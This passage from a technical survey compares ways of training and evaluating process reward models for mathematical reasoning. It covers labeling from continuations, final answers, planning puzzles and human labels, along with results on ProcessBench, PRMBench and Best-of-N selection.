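Suppose that adding step 2 of the bus solution lowers the probability of the correct answer, 21, from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the probability of 18 from 0.1 to 0.4. If 18 is the only wrong answer used, the score is −1.39 − 1.39, or about −2.8, which strongly suggests that the step is bad. The team uses four wrong answers, mostly generated by the model, and rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

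The wrong answers are essential to the formula. Lee and colleagues measured how often a PRM scores a random correct step above a random faulty one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The rate was 42% with only the first half of the formula, 73% with only the second half, and 77% with both. A step can apparently make the right answer more likely just by making the text look more like a finished solution, and comparing the right answer with wrong ones cancels that effect.

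These labels beat plain success rates by about 7 points on *ProcessBench* and took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated text to produce, compared with success rates. The team found the scores unreliable at the start of a solution, when the model is still far from any answer. Using continuations for only the first step raised the average from 34.6 to 36.8 and took 30% of the time.

These results support using the method in place of continuations to save compute. They don't show how it compares with Qwen's PRM, since Lee and colleagues didn't include that model and trained a smaller one, Qwen3-4B-Base, on far less data.

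### Learning where the error is from the final answer

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) trains a PRM without step labels. It assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is. The PRM predicts the probability that each prefix contains an error, and a formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution. Training compares that prediction with whether the final answer is right, so the PRM must learn which steps are wrong from final-answer correctness alone.

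The obvious formula takes the highest error probability in the solution. When the team tried it, the PRM turned into an ORM. It made a useful prediction at the last step, where a final answer is visible, and gave every earlier prefix the same meaningless value. The team therefore uses a weighted average in which suspicious steps count for more:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

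This is close to the maximum when τ is small and close to a plain average when τ is large. The team proves that, under mild assumptions and with a small enough τ, the correct step labels are the unique best solution to the training problem. In its main experiments, however, it set τ to 1. Since every *p* lies between 0 and 1, the most suspicious step then counts at most *e* ≈ 2.7 times as much as the least suspicious one, so the result is closer to an average than to the maximum. The team acknowledges a trade-off between what the theory requires and what works.

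The main comparison uses the Math-Shepherd solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels averaged 27.8 on *ProcessBench*. The new method, which discarded those labels and used only whether each final answer was right, reached 40.2. It scored higher on all four sets, with OlympiadBench rising from 12.7 to 26.2. In this comparison, the model learned more from the final answers alone than from the Monte Carlo labels derived from them.

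The same experiments also show that the labels were still usable. PQM, an earlier method, keeps Math-Shepherd's labels but trains the model only to rank steps before the first labelled error above those after it. It averaged 38.1, ten points more than a model trained on the same labels with the ordinary loss. Part of that gap may come from the cut-off between right and wrong, which the team tuned for PQM on the MATH portion of *ProcessBench* but left at its default for the ordinary PRM. The team also chose τ on that portion.

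According to the limitations section, the method still trails human step labels. In a further experiment that suggests why, the team reduced the human step labels in PRM800K to a single verdict per solution, whether it contains any error, and trained a 4B model on these verdicts. With τ at 0.2, the model nearly matched one trained on the full step labels. A human verdict differs from an answer check mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Identifying those solutions may therefore matter about as much as locating each error.

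### Labels without known answers

All of these methods need an answer key. Gadetsky and colleagues proposed a PRM in May 2026 that doesn't, and that learns without human labels either. They place a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step, and read off how probable a general language model finds each sign. For a suspected error at step *j*, the score is

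$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

For the bus solution, the score for *j* = 2 is high if the model predicts a plus after step 1 and a minus after step 2.

This method takes the judge model's label from its probabilities instead of a written verdict. The team adds joint scoring, which puts several marked solutions one after another in the same text, so that the earlier ones serve as worked examples when the model rates the next. The team then trains a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose error positions with a high joint score. They had to correct for the joint score becoming very high when every solution in the batch was marked as having its error at the same step, whether or not the marks were correct.

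The scoring model and the PRM are both versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training solutions come from PRM800K without their labels. On *ProcessBench*, the PRM scores 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four sets, from easiest to hardest, and averages 48.4. The average is 37.2 when the same model scores one solution at a time and those scores are used to choose error positions, so joint scoring and training together add about 11 points. The gain is largest on the two olympiad-level sets, at about 13 points each.

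The result is close to the 46.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from a 72B judge's labels on 860,000 solutions, although the comparison is rough because the base models differ. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their PRM may trail the best supervised ones at locating errors, and it scores 25 points below Qwen's despite having twice as many parameters. Their case for it is that they found it competitive at choosing answers and in reinforcement learning.

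### Exact labels from planning problems

A different way to avoid noisy labels is to choose problems for which a program can work out the label. In addition to retraining on human labels, Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sokoban and stacking blocks. A formal language called PDDL describes what each move requires and what it changes, and a planning program finds the shortest solution from any position. The label follows from fixed rules:

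| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Not allowed in this position | 0 |
| Allowed, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Allowed, but the best plan must then return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

A set of 14,714 problems, translated into simple English sentences, yielded about 985,000 labelled steps. The labelling ran on ordinary processors and didn't require sampling continuations. Most of these labels describe how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct, so a legal move that wastes time loses part of its score even though it isn't an error. Unlike a success rate computed from sampled continuations, the label doesn't depend on how good a particular language model is.

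The sentences are stilted, so the team mixed them with existing mathematics data. Adding them to Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels raised the *ProcessBench* average from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. Training Qwen's released 7B PRM further on them raised its average from 73.5 to 73.6.

Adding exact labels from puzzles helps less as the original labels improve, at least for mathematics. The puzzle labels can make up for part of the weakness of poor mathematical labels, but a model already trained on good ones gains almost nothing. None of the PRMs that Pisano and Navigli trained from the Qwen mathematics model performed nearly as well as the one Qwen had released.

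### Stretching a few human labels with final answers

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined two sources in September 2026. They used a random fifth of PRM800K for human step labels and a much larger pool of solutions with only a verdict on the outcome. To connect them, their PRM predicts two things about each step: the probability *b* that it breaks a sound argument, and the probability *r* that it repairs a broken one. The score *g*, the probability that the argument is sound so far, then follows from the previous one:

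$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,r_t$$

Suppose the bus solution has a score of 0.95 after step 1, and the model gives step 2 a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of a repair. The score falls to about 0.10. The addition in step 3 is correct but doesn't repair the earlier mistake, so with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.02, the score is still only about 0.11. A PRM that judges each step separately might give step 3 a score of 0.85. The formula also lets the score recover if a later step corrects the mistake, which a rule based on the first error does not.

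The last score depends on every earlier step, so an error in predicting the outcome also adjusts the predictions for those steps. When the team prevented this adjustment, the *ProcessBench* score fell from 65.8 to 61.8. Removing repairs lowered the score by 1.3 points. Human labels alone gave 58.3 and outcomes alone gave 56.2, so each contained information that the other lacked.

The score of 65.8 is the highest of any method described here apart from Qwen's. A language model had already filtered the outcome data to remove solutions whose answer and reasoning seemed to disagree, so the score doesn't come from final answers alone. It also depends on a newer base model, Qwen3-4B. Gan and colleagues report that their PRM beats Qwen's in guided search and reinforcement learning, but a 1.7B version trained the same way lost to Qwen's PRM in search on MATH problems, so the base model accounts for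 some of the advantage.

### Qwen's claim after the repairs

| Method | Source of supervision | Base of the PRM | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by self-confidence | Continuations | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 |
| Noise-aware training | Continuations, 7B judge, the PRM's own scores | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4 |
| Answer probabilities | Known and wrong answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 |
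| Planning problems | Human labels and a planning program | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 62.9 |
| Unsupervised PRM | A model's own probabilities | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.4 |
| Weakest step | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 |
| Break and repair | Some human labels, filtered outcomes | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 |
| Qwen's released PRM | Continuations and a 72B judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 73.5 |

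No later method outperforms Qwen's PRM on *ProcessBench*, but none was trained on comparable data. Qwen's model probably trained on about 1.5 million solutions, roughly eight times as many as the larger set of corrected continuations. In the closest thing to a fair comparison, Ding and colleagues applied consensus filtering themselves, with QwQ-32B as the judge and 100,000 samples. Training on plain Monte Carlo labels that the judge had confirmed gave an average score of 52.5. Training on about the same number of corrected labels gave 56.8 without a judge and 60.8 with one.

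At this size, correcting the labels helped more than filtering the uncorrected ones with a strong judge. Qwen's smaller filtered set, about 344,000 solutions, also scored no better than roughly 47. The released PRM may owe its lead as much to the quantity and variety of its filtered data as to the judge. Only a run with corrected labels on more than a million solutions could settle this. More data may not improve the score, since Qwen's plain labels gained nothing between 860,000 and three million solutions.

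In these experiments, Monte Carlo labels were worse than judge labels when success counts were used without correction, with averages between 27.7 and 30.4 in the four 2026 comparisons described above. Corrected labels, also derived from continuations, beat the 46.5 from Qwen's judge with less than a quarter as many samples. That judge dates from 2024, and a better one would raise the 46.5, so this doesn't establish that corrected labels match judges in general.

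None of these repairs resolves Qwen's other objection, that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Ding and colleagues say that continuations can't handle such solutions, and their method labels all of them correct. Discounting continuations that repair an error doesn't help if the error is never repaired, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* lists the same problem among its limitations. Such solutions are most common on olympiad-level problems, where Qwen's PRM also has its widest lead. On OlympiadBench, Qwen's PRM scores 67.5, while none of the PRMs described above that learned only from answer keys or continuations exceeds 46.

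## Best-of-N results and where the lowest scores fall

Zhang and colleagues trained three PRMs to compare sources of step labels. The choice of labels made a large difference on *ProcessBench* but a very small one in Best-of-8, where the order was also reversed. In Best-of-8, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels picked the most correct answers and the one trained on human labels picked the fewest. Zhang and colleagues attributed this discrepancy to a flaw in Best-of-N.

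Best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if one of its steps is wrong. A PRM can therefore lose a point by giving the wrong step a low score and rejecting the solution. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who tune their PRMs for Best-of-N end up with models that mainly score the final answer, as an ORM does.

A strict PRM can lose points in this way only on problems where the policy model reaches the right answer but never by sound steps. Suppose that seven of eight solutions to the bus problem end in 18, and the eighth reaches the correct answer, 21, because two mistakes cancel out. All eight are faulty, so a perfect step checker has no basis for ranking the eighth above the others, while a model that recognizes right answers picks it and scores. If one of the other seven had reached 21 by sound steps, the perfect checker would have picked that one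 and scored too.

### A reversal of one point

The three PRMs below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which also wrote the eight candidate solutions to each problem.

| Training labels | Best-of-8, seven test sets | Best-of-8 without Minerva Math | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 860,000 solutions | 65.9 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge, the same solutions | 65.3 | 69.7 | 46.5 |
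| Human, PRM800K | 64.9 | 69.6 | 56.5 |
| None (majority vote) | 66.2 | 70.4 | – |

Minerva Math accounts for about 0.7 points of the one-point gap between Monte Carlo and human labels. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels picked the right answer for 13 more of its 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems than the PRM trained on human labels. Without this test set, the averages for Monte Carlo, judge and human labels are within 0.4 points of one another. On OlympiadBench, the order is the same as on *ProcessBench*, with human labels at 44.0, judge labels at 43.7 and Monte Carlo labels at 43.6.

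The reversal also depends on which Monte Carlo labels are used. Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs from this base model on Monte Carlo labels, and only two scored above the 64.9 of the PRM trained on human labels. Hard labels gave 65.9 with 860,000 solutions and 65.5 with the full set of over three million. Soft labels on the full set gave 64.4, and the public Math-Shepherd labels gave 64.3.

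Drawing new candidate solutions can change a result by as much as changing the labels does. Ding and colleagues repeated Best-of-8 with new solutions from the same policy model, using four of the seven test sets and the minimum step score. Skywork's 7B PRM beat majority vote by 0.6 points, 69.3 to 68.7. In Zhang and colleagues' results for the same four sets and scoring rule, it trailed majority vote by 0.4 points, 68.6 to 69.0. The margin differed by one point between the two runs, as much as the difference between Monte Carlo and human labels.

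All three PRMs in the table scored below majority vote. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a larger gap for the PRM trained on human labels. Across five policy models, choosing the solution the PRM scored highest gave an average accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 57.1% for majority vote. Weighting each vote by the PRM's score raised the accuracy of majority vote only to 57.4%.

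Best-of-8 and *ProcessBench* scores are inversely related only in the label comparison. Qwen's released 7B PRM leads all other PRMs of its size on both *ProcessBench* and Best-of-8, where it scores 67.6. This suggests that being good at finding errors does not greatly lower Best-of-N scores. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test set for judging the steps of agents that use tools, models that judge whole runs more accurately also tend to judge steps more accurately, though some that judge whole runs about equally well differ markedly on steps.

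### Errors behind right answers

Zhang and colleagues next measured how often PRMs find the wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. *ProcessBench* contains 521 such solutions. Skywork's 7B PRM located the error in 14.3% of the 161 from OlympiadBench and 13.1% of the 259 from Omni-MATH. Qwen's 7B PRM located it in 48.4% and 56.0% of the same two sets.

The published averages give each of the four sets equal weight, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork's PRM averages 27.8%, partly because it found the error in four of the seven GSM8K solutions. Over all 521 solutions, it located 16.5% of the errors, compared with 33% for the PRM trained on human labels, 56% for Qwen's 7B PRM and 66% for Qwen's 72B PRM.

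Testing whether a right answer makes a PRM more likely to miss errors requires comparing these figures with results on solutions that end in a wrong answer, because a weak PRM misses errors in every kind of solution. Subtracting the right-answer cases from each PRM's results on all faulty solutions gives the share of errors it located in the 500 wrong-answer solutions from each set.

| PRM | MATH, wrong answer | MATH, right answer | OlympiadBench, wrong answer | OlympiadBench, right answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer |
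|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base model, Math-Shepherd's labels | 20.6% | 9.6% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Skywork, 7B | 47.0% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen base model, human labels | 47.6% | 50.0% | 37.0% | 31.7% | 30.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen's released PRM, 7B | 68.0% | 68.1% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 54.8% | 56.0% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found errors at most about half as often in solutions with correct final answers as in those with incorrect ones. This is expected from Qwen's account, since Monte Carlo labeling tends to mark every step of a solution with a correct answer as correct. The PRM trained on human labels showed no such drop on MATH and only small drops on the harder sets.

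On MATH, Skywork's PRM was clearly more lenient towards solutions with right answers. On the two olympiad-level sets, it missed more than four fifths of the errors whether or not the final answer was right, so its low figures there mostly reflect a general difficulty in finding errors. Qwen's 7B PRM dropped by almost ten points on OlympiadBench.

A PRM that fails to locate an error may still give the solution a low score. The test counts a flag on the wrong step as a miss, and Skywork's PRM raised many such flags. It rejected 68% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so it may well have rejected many flawed ones for the wrong reason. Best-of-N depends on how the PRM ranks the candidates, which the detection rates do not show. Zhang and colleagues infer that tolerance for hidden errors inflates Best-of-N scores. Measuring the inflation would have required people to check the reasoning in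 the solutions that each PRM picked.

### Lowest scores at the final step

To support the claim about outcome scoring, Zhang and colleagues recorded which step of each candidate solution received the lowest score. It was the final step in more than 40% of solutions for four PRMs: Skywork's 7B PRM, the original Math-Shepherd PRM, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2. The share was much lower for Qwen's two released PRMs.

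These PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step far more often than chance would produce. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* that solutions by the same policy model average 9.7 steps, so a randomly placed lowest score would fall on the final step about 10% of the time. The final step usually states the answer. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest score also has the most influence on the solution's overall score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these PRMs had shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

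A perfect value model would produce much the same pattern. It would put its lowest score on the final step of every solution with a wrong answer, because by then no continuation can reach the right answer. In the bus problem, for example, the chance of success fell from 0.75 to 0 over the solution that ends in 18, and rose from 0.75 to 1 over the correct one. Majority vote was right on 66.2% of the problems, which suggests that at least a third of the single solutions were wrong. A perfect value model would therefore put its lowest score on the final step in at least a third of cases, and a share above 40% is not much higher.

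A low score on the final step can also be correct. A solution to the bus problem may correctly find that 19 pupils cycle or walk, then give 19 as the number who take the bus. Its only mistake is in the final step, so a good PRM should give that step the lowest score. The position of the lowest score also means little if all the scores are high. A solution scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96 is still counted as having its lowest score at the end, even though every step scored well.

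The published shares of solutions with the lowest score at the end combine all eight solutions to each problem. Separate shares for right and wrong answers would have been more informative, because a value model should put its lowest score at the end almost only when the answer is wrong, while a step checker should put it at the first error, whether or not the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to developers optimizing their PRMs for Best-of-N, but they compared finished models from different teams. Differences in training could explain the shift equally well. The Math-Shepherd PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels. The EurusPRM models take their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions, so they depended on outcomes from the beginning. Skywork has not disclosed its labels. To test the explanation, a team could train a single PRM, keep both the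 version that does best in Best-of-N and the version that does best on *ProcessBench*, and compare where their lowest scores fall.

### Scoring a solution by its last step

If a PRM mostly scores outcomes, selecting answers by its last score should work about as well as selecting them by all its scores together. Zhang and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix for two policy models from the Qwen2.5-Math series. The numbers below are Best-of-8 averages over the same seven test sets.

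| PRM | 7B policy, product | 7B policy, minimum | 7B policy, last | 72B policy, product | 72B policy, minimum | 72B policy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 7B | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1, 7B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2, 7B | 62.0 | 63.0 | 58.9 | 67.7 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
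| Qwen base model, Math-Shepherd's labels | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen base model, human labels | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen's released PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

The first four PRMs all have many of their lowest scores at the end, but that does not predict whether the last score is enough. With the 7B policy model, using only the last score instead of the product of the step scores raises the result for Skywork's PRM by 0.8 points, makes no real difference for the Math-Shepherd PRM, and lowers the results for the EurusPRM models by about three points. The earlier steps must therefore have supplied useful information in the EurusPRM models.

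With the 72B policy model, Skywork's PRM averages 1.5 points lower when it ranks solutions by the last step's score instead of the product of all step scores. Almost all of the drop comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions, where accuracy falls from 76.3% to 66.7%. On the other six sets, the average barely changes, from 68.0% to 67.9%. The two RLHFlow PRMs drop even more on MMLU STEM, by 16 and 13 points. This may be because the last step of a multiple-choice solution often just names a letter, which gives a PRM less to judge, but nobody has tested this.

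Zhang and colleagues also argued more generally that the last score suits PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum suit PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their plot of PRMs trained on the different label sources supports this, and it agrees with the two 2024 papers described earlier, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*.

The appendix gives weaker support. It covers four PRMs known to use Monte Carlo labels: the original Math-Shepherd PRM, the two from RLHFlow, and Qwen's base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Two policy models give eight comparisons between the last score and the product. The last score does better in only one, at 65.4 against 64.3 for the Qwen model with the 7B policy. For human labels, the claim holds in both comparisons, though using the last score lowers the results by only 0.2 and 0.8 points.

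An outside test also contradicts the claim for Qwen's own PRM. Cinquin and colleagues ran Best-of-8 on 23 test sets with Qwen's released 7B PRM and the same 7B policy model. The last score gave the highest average, 72.7%, followed by the minimum at 72.2%, the average at 72.1% and the product at 72.0%. The differences between these four rules were not statistically significant, but the last score did significantly beat majority vote, which averaged 71.4%.

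Six of the test sets appear in both studies. Zhang and colleagues found that the product beat the last score on all six, while Cinquin and colleagues found the last score ahead on four and level on the other two. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues got 88.0% with the product and 87.2% with the last score, while Cinquin and colleagues got 87.3% with the product and 88.2% with the last score. On OlympiadBench, the product led by 2.1 points in the first study and trailed by 1.7 in the second. Both studies used the same PRM, policy model and number of candidates, so differences of this size may come from the particular solutions each team sampled.

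Cinquin and colleagues also found that the correlation between this PRM's step scores and a correct final answer rises towards the end of a solution. It is about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A perfect step checker would show a similar rise, because it couldn't detect at step 2 a mistake that is first made in step 8. The rise is therefore not evidence that a PRM has become an outcome scorer.

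### Different choices, equal accuracy

Some aggregation rules perform poorly. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, taking the highest step score gave 68.8% and summing the scores gave 67.6%, both well below majority vote. One good step is weak evidence that the others are good, and a sum grows with every added step, so it favours long solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also reports poor results for the maximum and good ones for the average and the minimum.

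The reasonable rules give similar accuracy but often choose different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product for a solution of *n* steps and so removes the penalty for length. Qwen's 7B PRM scored 32 solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview for each of 500 GSM8K problems and 500 MATH problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
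|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 |
| The two rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| Both of these solutions had a right answer | 107 | 149 |
| Right answers, product | 447 | 372 |
| Right answers, geometric mean | 447 | 369 |

On MATH, the rules disagreed about the best solution in 43% of cases, but the number of problems they got right differed by three. Comparing final answers cannot show whether one rule picked better reasoning, but the reasoning here seems to have been about equally good. When people compared 140 pairs of solutions that different rules had picked using this PRM's scores, the majority had no preference in 137 pairs.

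Zheng then tested a known weakness of the product of step scores. Every step score is below 1, so leaving out a step usually raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. If a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, removing the third raises the product from 0.45 to 0.65, provided the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87.

Zheng removed a necessary step from a solution without changing its answer, had the PRM rescore the shortened text, and put it back among the candidates. He then counted how often this changed the selected solution. Across seven reward models and both test sets, the selection changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product. For Qwen's 7B PRM, the difference was only 1.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, too small for an exact test to rule out chance. Qwen's PRM apparently lowers its scores for the remaining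 steps enough to offset most of the advantage of a shorter solution, though Zheng did not measure this directly.

Recent comparisons still differ in the rule they use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for PRMs that classify each step as right or wrong, and the minimum for three others whose original papers had used it. One of the PRMs it scores by the product was trained with Ding and colleagues' method, although they had used the minimum. Gan and colleagues use the last score for every PRM they compare. Their PRM slightly outperforms Qwen's by that rule on 500 MATH problems, averaged over six policy models and candidate counts from 8 to 128. But the last score was the worst of the three rules for Qwen's 7B PRM in Qwen's own tests, so a lead this small could depend on the rule.

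### An ORM that chooses as well as a PRM

The best evidence that Best-of-N fails to measure step checking comes from Qwen's older 72B ORM, which chose answers about as well as the 72B PRM but was far worse at finding errors. In Best-of-8, the ORM came within 0.4 points of the PRM with the 7B policy model and led by 0.1 with the 72B policy model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ORM on *ProcessBench* by having it score each solution after every step. Its F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

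With 64 candidates, the ORM's small lead comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. The ORM picked 11 right answers there and the PRM picked seven. Without that set, the PRM leads by 66.3 to 65.3. The two models are roughly equal overall, but they differ widely on a set of 500 MATH problems, where the PRM reached 87.8% and the ORM reached only 82.0%, which is below the 84.2% for majority vote.

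How a model compares candidate solutions can affect its best-of-N score more than the source of a PRM's labels does. Zhang and colleagues used the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to choose among the same eight solutions in two ways. It scored 65.3 when it judged each solution separately and they kept the one with the highest share of correct steps. It scored 67.6, the same as Qwen's 7B PRM, when it compared the solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. This 2.3-point difference is more than twice the gap between Monte Carlo and human labels. Judging solutions separately can produce many ties, because every solution in which the model finds no error gets 100%.

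The ranking of the PRMs can change with the policy model. Ding and colleagues repeated their Best-of-8 test with solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| RLHFlow PRM, Mistral data | 68.7 | 53.3 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 69.2 | 57.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 69.3 | 57.5 |
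| PRM with human labels | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 70.1 | 55.4 |
| Perfect selector | 75.7 | 65.0 |

Qwen's PRM drops from joint first place among the PRMs they tested to behind Skywork's and both EurusPRM models, three of the four that Zhang and colleagues had described as outcome-oriented. The labels are one possible cause, though Ding and colleagues discuss them to explain a different result, that Qwen's PRM far outperforms theirs on *ProcessBench* but not in Best-of-N. They argue that Monte Carlo labels teach a model to recognize a good solution as a whole, which Best-of-N rewards, while judge labels teach it to find the exact error.

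This explanation of the new ranking fits the PRMs in the table poorly. The RLHFlow PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels but did no better than majority vote. The EurusPRM models learned from outcomes without sampled continuations, and the source of Skywork's labels is unknown. Qwen's PRM may have scored Llama's solutions less accurately because it was trained only on solutions by Qwen models. Whatever the reason, a team choosing among Llama's answers would get more right with Skywork's PRM, despite its much lower score on *ProcessBench*.

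Best-of-N selection can also combine evidence about individual steps with evidence about final outcomes. Gan and colleagues added verdicts on final answers to the step labels of one of their baseline PRMs and raised its average Best-of-N accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%. *AgentProcessBench* describes a selector that filters eight attempts at a task by their predicted outcome, then uses step scores to choose among those left. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, this improved selection for every model that generated attempts.

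## Outside benchmarks and newer step checkers

The Qwen team built *ProcessBench*, and Qwen models wrote most of its solutions, so the 31-point gap on it between Qwen's and Skywork's 7B PRMs needs checking on other tests. Three later benchmarks cover both models. For *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) and *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o inserted errors into correct solutions. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues had people mark the mistakes that recent models made on their own. The *Hard2Verify* scores below come from a table in the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026).

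| Test | Source of the errors | Skywork PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | models' own mistakes | 42.1 | 73.5 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify, first error | models' own mistakes | 8.4 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| PRMBench | inserted by GPT-4o | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Socratic-PRMBench | inserted by GPT-4o | 43.6 | 68.0 | – |

The tests use different scoring rules, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Qwen's 7B PRM leads Skywork's by 24 to 31 points on three of the tests and by less than half a point on *PRMBench*.

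### How PRMBench makes its errors

Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K's training and test sets and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw. Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, checked that each change was plausible, was wrong in the intended way and differed from the original. A ninth category consists of 165 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview and tests whether a checker accepts more than one route to an answer. The set has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. The solutions average 13.4 steps, nearly twice as many as those in *ProcessBench*.

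The main score is the average of two ordinary F1 scores, one for recognizing right steps and one for recognizing wrong steps:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F_1^{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_1^{\text{wrong}}$$

About 15% of the steps are wrong, so a checker that approved every step would get about 92 on the first part and 0 on the second, for a score of 46. Three volunteers who judged a sample of 450 solutions scored 83.8, and the best general models scored 68.8.

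| Group | Flaws inserted | Skywork, 7B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 72B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | redundant steps, circular reasoning | 59.6 | 52.1 | 54.6 | 64.6 |
| Soundness | false claims, contradictions, rules that don't apply | 68.5 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 72.1 |
| Sensitivity | missing conditions, subtly altered statements | 73.3 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

The sensitivity group also includes the correct alternative solutions. The scores for o1-mini come from a subset of 394 samples. Qwen's 72B PRM scores higher on soundness and sensitivity than all four proprietary models that Song and colleagues tested, and trails only on simplicity. These results no longer support their claim that even the best open PRMs fail to match general models from companies such as OpenAI and Google.

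Simplicity, or spotting redundant steps, is a different skill from finding errors. Neither of Qwen's two sources of labels would normally mark a redundant but correct step as wrong, because the judge looks for errors and such a step doesn't stop continuations from reaching the answer. Qwen's 7B PRM accordingly flags only 3.5% of the redundant steps, while Skywork's flags 24.2%.

Even among the soundness cases, some steps labelled wrong contain nothing false. In one published example, the task is to compute

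$$\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right)$$

The solution correctly reduces this to a product of squared sines. GPT-4o then added several steps that use the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. After those steps, the solution reaches the right answer, 1/8. Steps 8 to 15 are all labeled "wrong", but step 9 only states the formula, which is true, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12. Google's Gemini 2.0 thinking model lost points for approving steps 9 and 11.

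### Why the two PRMs come out level

The two 7B PRMs reach the same score but make different errors. Skywork's accepts 88.5% of the correct steps and flags 42.7% of the wrong ones, while Qwen's accepts 95.4% and flags 30.6%. Skywork's flags what appears to be the first wrong step of a solution 56.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Qwen's.

*PRMBench* scores each step separately, so a false alarm makes only one step count as wrong. In *ProcessBench*, a false alarm before the first error makes the whole solution count as wrong. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that false alarms are independent and that seven correct steps come before the first error, which is close to the *PRMBench* average. Skywork's PRM would accept all seven steps 43% of the time (0.885⁷) and flag the error in 56.6% of those cases, so it would locate about 24% of the errors. Qwen's would locate about 27%. On a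 correct solution of 13 steps, Skywork's PRM would raise no false alarm 20% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen's. Under the *ProcessBench* rule, these rates give F1 scores of about 22 for Skywork's PRM and 36 for Qwen's.

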